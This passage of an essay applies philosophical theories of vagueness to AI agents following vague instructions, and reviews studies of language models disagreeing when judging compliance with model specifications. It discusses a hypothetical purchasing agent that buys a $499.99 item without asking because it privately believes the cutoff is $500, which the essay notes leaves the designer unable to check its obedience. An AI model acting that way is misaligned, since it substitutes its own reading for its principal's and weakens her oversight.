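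The example sets the harm of overstepping at 20, whether a purchase is just over the cutoff or far above it. But the designer would hardly mind an unapproved $500 purchase much more than an unapproved $499 one. If the harm to her grows gradually with the price, the agent could weigh that harm against the burden of asking and ignore the cutoff. A sudden jump makes sense only if disobeying her is bad in itself, apart from what she loses. In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, Hawthorne (2022) defends the epistemicist approach to moral vagueness and argues that the sorites paradox can inform ethics on questions about continuity. One such question seems to be whether a wrong can begin at exactly $500, when nothing else changes by more than a dollar.

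### An agent that alone knows the cutoff

Suppose a second agent knows that the cutoff is exactly $500 and buys a monitor for $499.99 without asking. If epistemicism is true, the agent has done what the designer told it to do, but she has no way to check. With the $50 margin for error from earlier, she knows that purchases of up to $449 are not large, but she doesn't know whether a $499.99 purchase is.

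She could not tell this agent from one that has wrongly settled on $530, even by checking its record, because both ask about every clearly large purchase and neither asks about pens. They act differently only on orders between $500 and $530, which she cannot classify herself.

Arguably, the second agent follows her intention perfectly. She wanted it to ask about large purchases, and the monitor was not one. We would not call an employee disobedient for weighing parcels more accurately than his employer could.

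But an employer can buy a better scale and check the employee's work. The designer presumably gave her instruction to keep some control over spending, and she has less control if she cannot tell whether the agent is obeying. On this view, the agent should buy without asking only when she can recognise that the purchase is not large. It would ask about every order above $449, even though it knows that orders from $450 to $499.99 are not large.

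The agent can satisfy both standards for her actual instruction. If it asks about every purchase above $449, it never makes a large purchase without asking, and she can tell that this is so, though she has to answer some unnecessary questions. The standards conflict only when erring in either direction would violate the instruction, as with the one about invoices. If the agent knew that a $499.99 invoice was small, it would have to pay it at once to match the hidden cutoff, and she could not tell whether that was right.

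The limit of what she can recognise is hidden too. She doesn't always know what she knows, so if she also had to be sure that she could check the agent's work, the agent would have to start asking at $400. The agent doesn't need to locate either limit exactly, but it has to leave some room for doubt about them, which it can do with little trouble as long as asking is easy.

The agent could also tell her that it believes the cutoff is $500 and ask permission to buy anything cheaper. If she agrees, she has given it a new instruction that she can check without relying on its claim about the old one. Otherwise the agent decides for her what her words mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that using language models to interpret unclear terms risks shifting interpretive authority from publicly accountable people to those who design and deploy the models. The second agent similarly takes over some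 of the designer's authority, even though it is right about the cutoff.

### Is this ordinary uncertainty?

The expected-cost calculation treated the cutoff as an unknown fact, like the weight of a parcel no one has weighed. An epistemicist can accept this, but the calculation may not be valid under other theories of vagueness. *Decision making under indeterminacy* points out that the best accounts of how beliefs and desires fit together often presuppose a classical framework that many writers on vagueness reject.

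Schiffer thinks that vagueness produces a special kind of partial belief, an idea that Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, identifies as the starting point of Schiffer's approach. Ordinary partial belief, such as being 50 per cent confident that it will rain, should obey the rules of probability, but Schiffer holds that partial belief due to vagueness does not have to. The agent's calculation relied on those rules when, for example, it assumed that the probability that a purchase is large and the probability that it is not large add up to 1. If the agent's uncertainty about whether a $500 purchase is large is of Schiffer's special kind, we need another account of how it should affect the agent's actions.

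MacFarlane denies that there is any fact about the threshold to be uncertain about, and he supports this with examples of how people talk. When everyone knows the exact size of a middling apple, he finds it odd to say "I can't tell whether it's large" and more natural to say "I can't decide whether to count it as large." When people are comparing the apple with a baseball whose size they can only estimate, they can say "I can't tell whether it's as large as that baseball", but it would be strange to say that they can't decide whether to count it as that large. MacFarlane doubts that epistemicists can explain this difference. The evidence is suggestive, but people also say "I'm not sure whether that's a large purchase" when they know the price.

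On MacFarlane's account, people in a conversation keep track of pairs of a way the world might be and a threshold they might use. Suppose that a chair will cost between $480 and $520 with delivery, and that the cheapest order the designer has called large so far cost $500. She now says that the chair is a large purchase too. This rules out a $480 chair paired with a $500 threshold. The chair may still cost $480 if the threshold is lower, and the threshold may still be $500 if the chair costs more. MacFarlane treats the price as a matter of belief and the threshold as a matter of planning. If he is right, an agent that spreads its credence over possible thresholds is treating a decision nobody has made as an unknown fact.

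Even so, the agent can be uncertain in the ordinary way about what the designer would decide, or whether she would object to an order it placed without asking. Suppose it estimates a chance of (*x* − 400)/200 that she would object to an order of *x* dollars, and counts each objection as a loss of 20. It should then ask about anything above $410, as before, and Schiffer and MacFarlane have no reason to reject the calculation. They would disagree with the epistemicist mainly about what the agent learns when she answers. An epistemicist could treat her answer as evidence about an existing cutoff, whereas MacFarlane would treat it as her decision about how to use the words.

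### Judges and vague statutes

Judges also have to apply vague instructions written by people they usually cannot consult. In *What the Epistemic Account of Vagueness Means for Legal Interpretation*, Hunt (2016) considers what epistemicism would imply for judges. He imagines that Jane, out jogging at night, hears a child struggling in a large but shallow lake. She walks some yards into the water, then turns back, and the child drowns. The state charges her under a law that requires people to give "reasonable assistance" to anyone in grave danger if they can do so safely.

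In court, Jane presents a sorites argument that leads from a duty to take one step into the lake to a duty to take 500, a conclusion she calls absurd. The judge tells the jurors that the law appears to be indeterminate and that they must resolve the matter as best they can.

If epistemicism is true, the judge is wrong about the law. There is a last step that the law required, and Jane either gave reasonable assistance or did not. The jurors are trying to reach the correct verdict rather than filling a gap in the law, and they may be unable to know whether they have reached it.

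Hunt mentions the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's proposal to hold people liable only when they clearly could have helped without unreasonable risk or cost. If it is unclear whether the law can reasonably require a rescue from 25 to 50 yards away, nobody at that distance would be liable. As Hunt says, it is also unclear where the clear cases end. Feinberg would let juries decide where reasonable doubts begin, which Hunt accepts as a practical solution but not as an explanation of vagueness.

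Feinberg's proposal favours the person the court might punish. By the same reasoning, the designer might decide not to blame the agent for buying a $480 chair without asking. But the agent should not take that as permission to buy whenever it is in doubt, because its choice depends on how bad a mistake would be for her.

Hunt also argues that epistemicism may need to change before it can be applied to law. An epistemicist theory of legal interpretation would have to accept that vague legal statements are true or false and explain their vagueness as ignorance. Hunt thinks the philosopher Michael Moore's theory, which bases law on metaphysical truths, fails the second requirement. Ronald Dworkin's theory, which bases law on interpretation, is compatible with epistemicism only if the ignorance includes ignorance of normative considerations as well as of how people use words.

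The cutoff for the designer's instruction might similarly depend partly on what it would be reasonable for her to want to know about. If so, even a complete record of her reactions and of English usage wouldn't be enough to find it. An agent would also have to know how much oversight is reasonable, and "reasonable" is vague too.

A hidden boundary in a statute does not help citizens who cannot find it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the American void-for-vagueness doctrine, which requires laws to be clear enough to guide behaviour and prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts could keep this doctrine even if every vague statute had an exact boundary, because the doctrine concerns what people can work out from the law.

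### When models read the same rules differently

AI developers now write many instructions of this kind in model specifications, or constitutions, which describe in ordinary language how a model should behave. Developers also use models to judge whether responses comply with these documents, so researchers can test how much different models agree about what the rules require.

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from a constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They asked five openly available models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whether responses in real conversations with chatbots complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed in more than 85 per cent of conversations on two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about indicating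 "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

The models also differed in how broadly they interpreted rules. When a narrow and a broad reading led to opposite verdicts, all five favoured the broad one on average, though to different degrees and not for every rule. If purchasing agents have the same tendencies, two agents built on different models could start asking at different prices even with the same instruction.

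In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as following a task exactly and serving a business well. They gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. More than 70,000 of the requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

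They then had three models judge 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models against the company's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of the responses. Overall agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

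In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge model, o3, judged the response compliant because it contained nothing false. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the specification rather than to oversights by the judges.

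An epistemicist would say that when one judge calls a response compliant and another calls it non-compliant, one of them is wrong. But much of this disagreement may have little to do with vagueness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish a vague term, which has one meaning with blurred limits, from an ambiguous one, which has several separate meanings. "Accurate" could mean either "containing nothing false" or "leaving out nothing important", and a judge must choose between these meanings before asking where the cutoff lies. In many of the requests, principles also conflict with each other. The numbers therefore measure how often the models read the rules differently, but we can't tell from them how many cases were borderline. Newer models might also agree more often.

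He and colleagues reduced disagreement by rewording the rules. They had one model judge each response under twelve approaches to interpretation adapted from legal practice, and measured disagreement by the entropy of its verdicts, which is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly. Another model then reworded five of the rules that had caused the most disagreement. Average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when "minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

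But a reworded rule may not require the same thing. One rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and its replacement required the model not to "promote or condone" them. A response that doesn't mention torture satisfies the second rule but arguably not the first. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the new rule matches what its author intended. If the designer replaced "large purchase" with "purchase of $300 or more", every model would apply her instruction in the same way. But if the old cutoff was $500, they would all ask her about $300 orders, which her original instruction did not cover.
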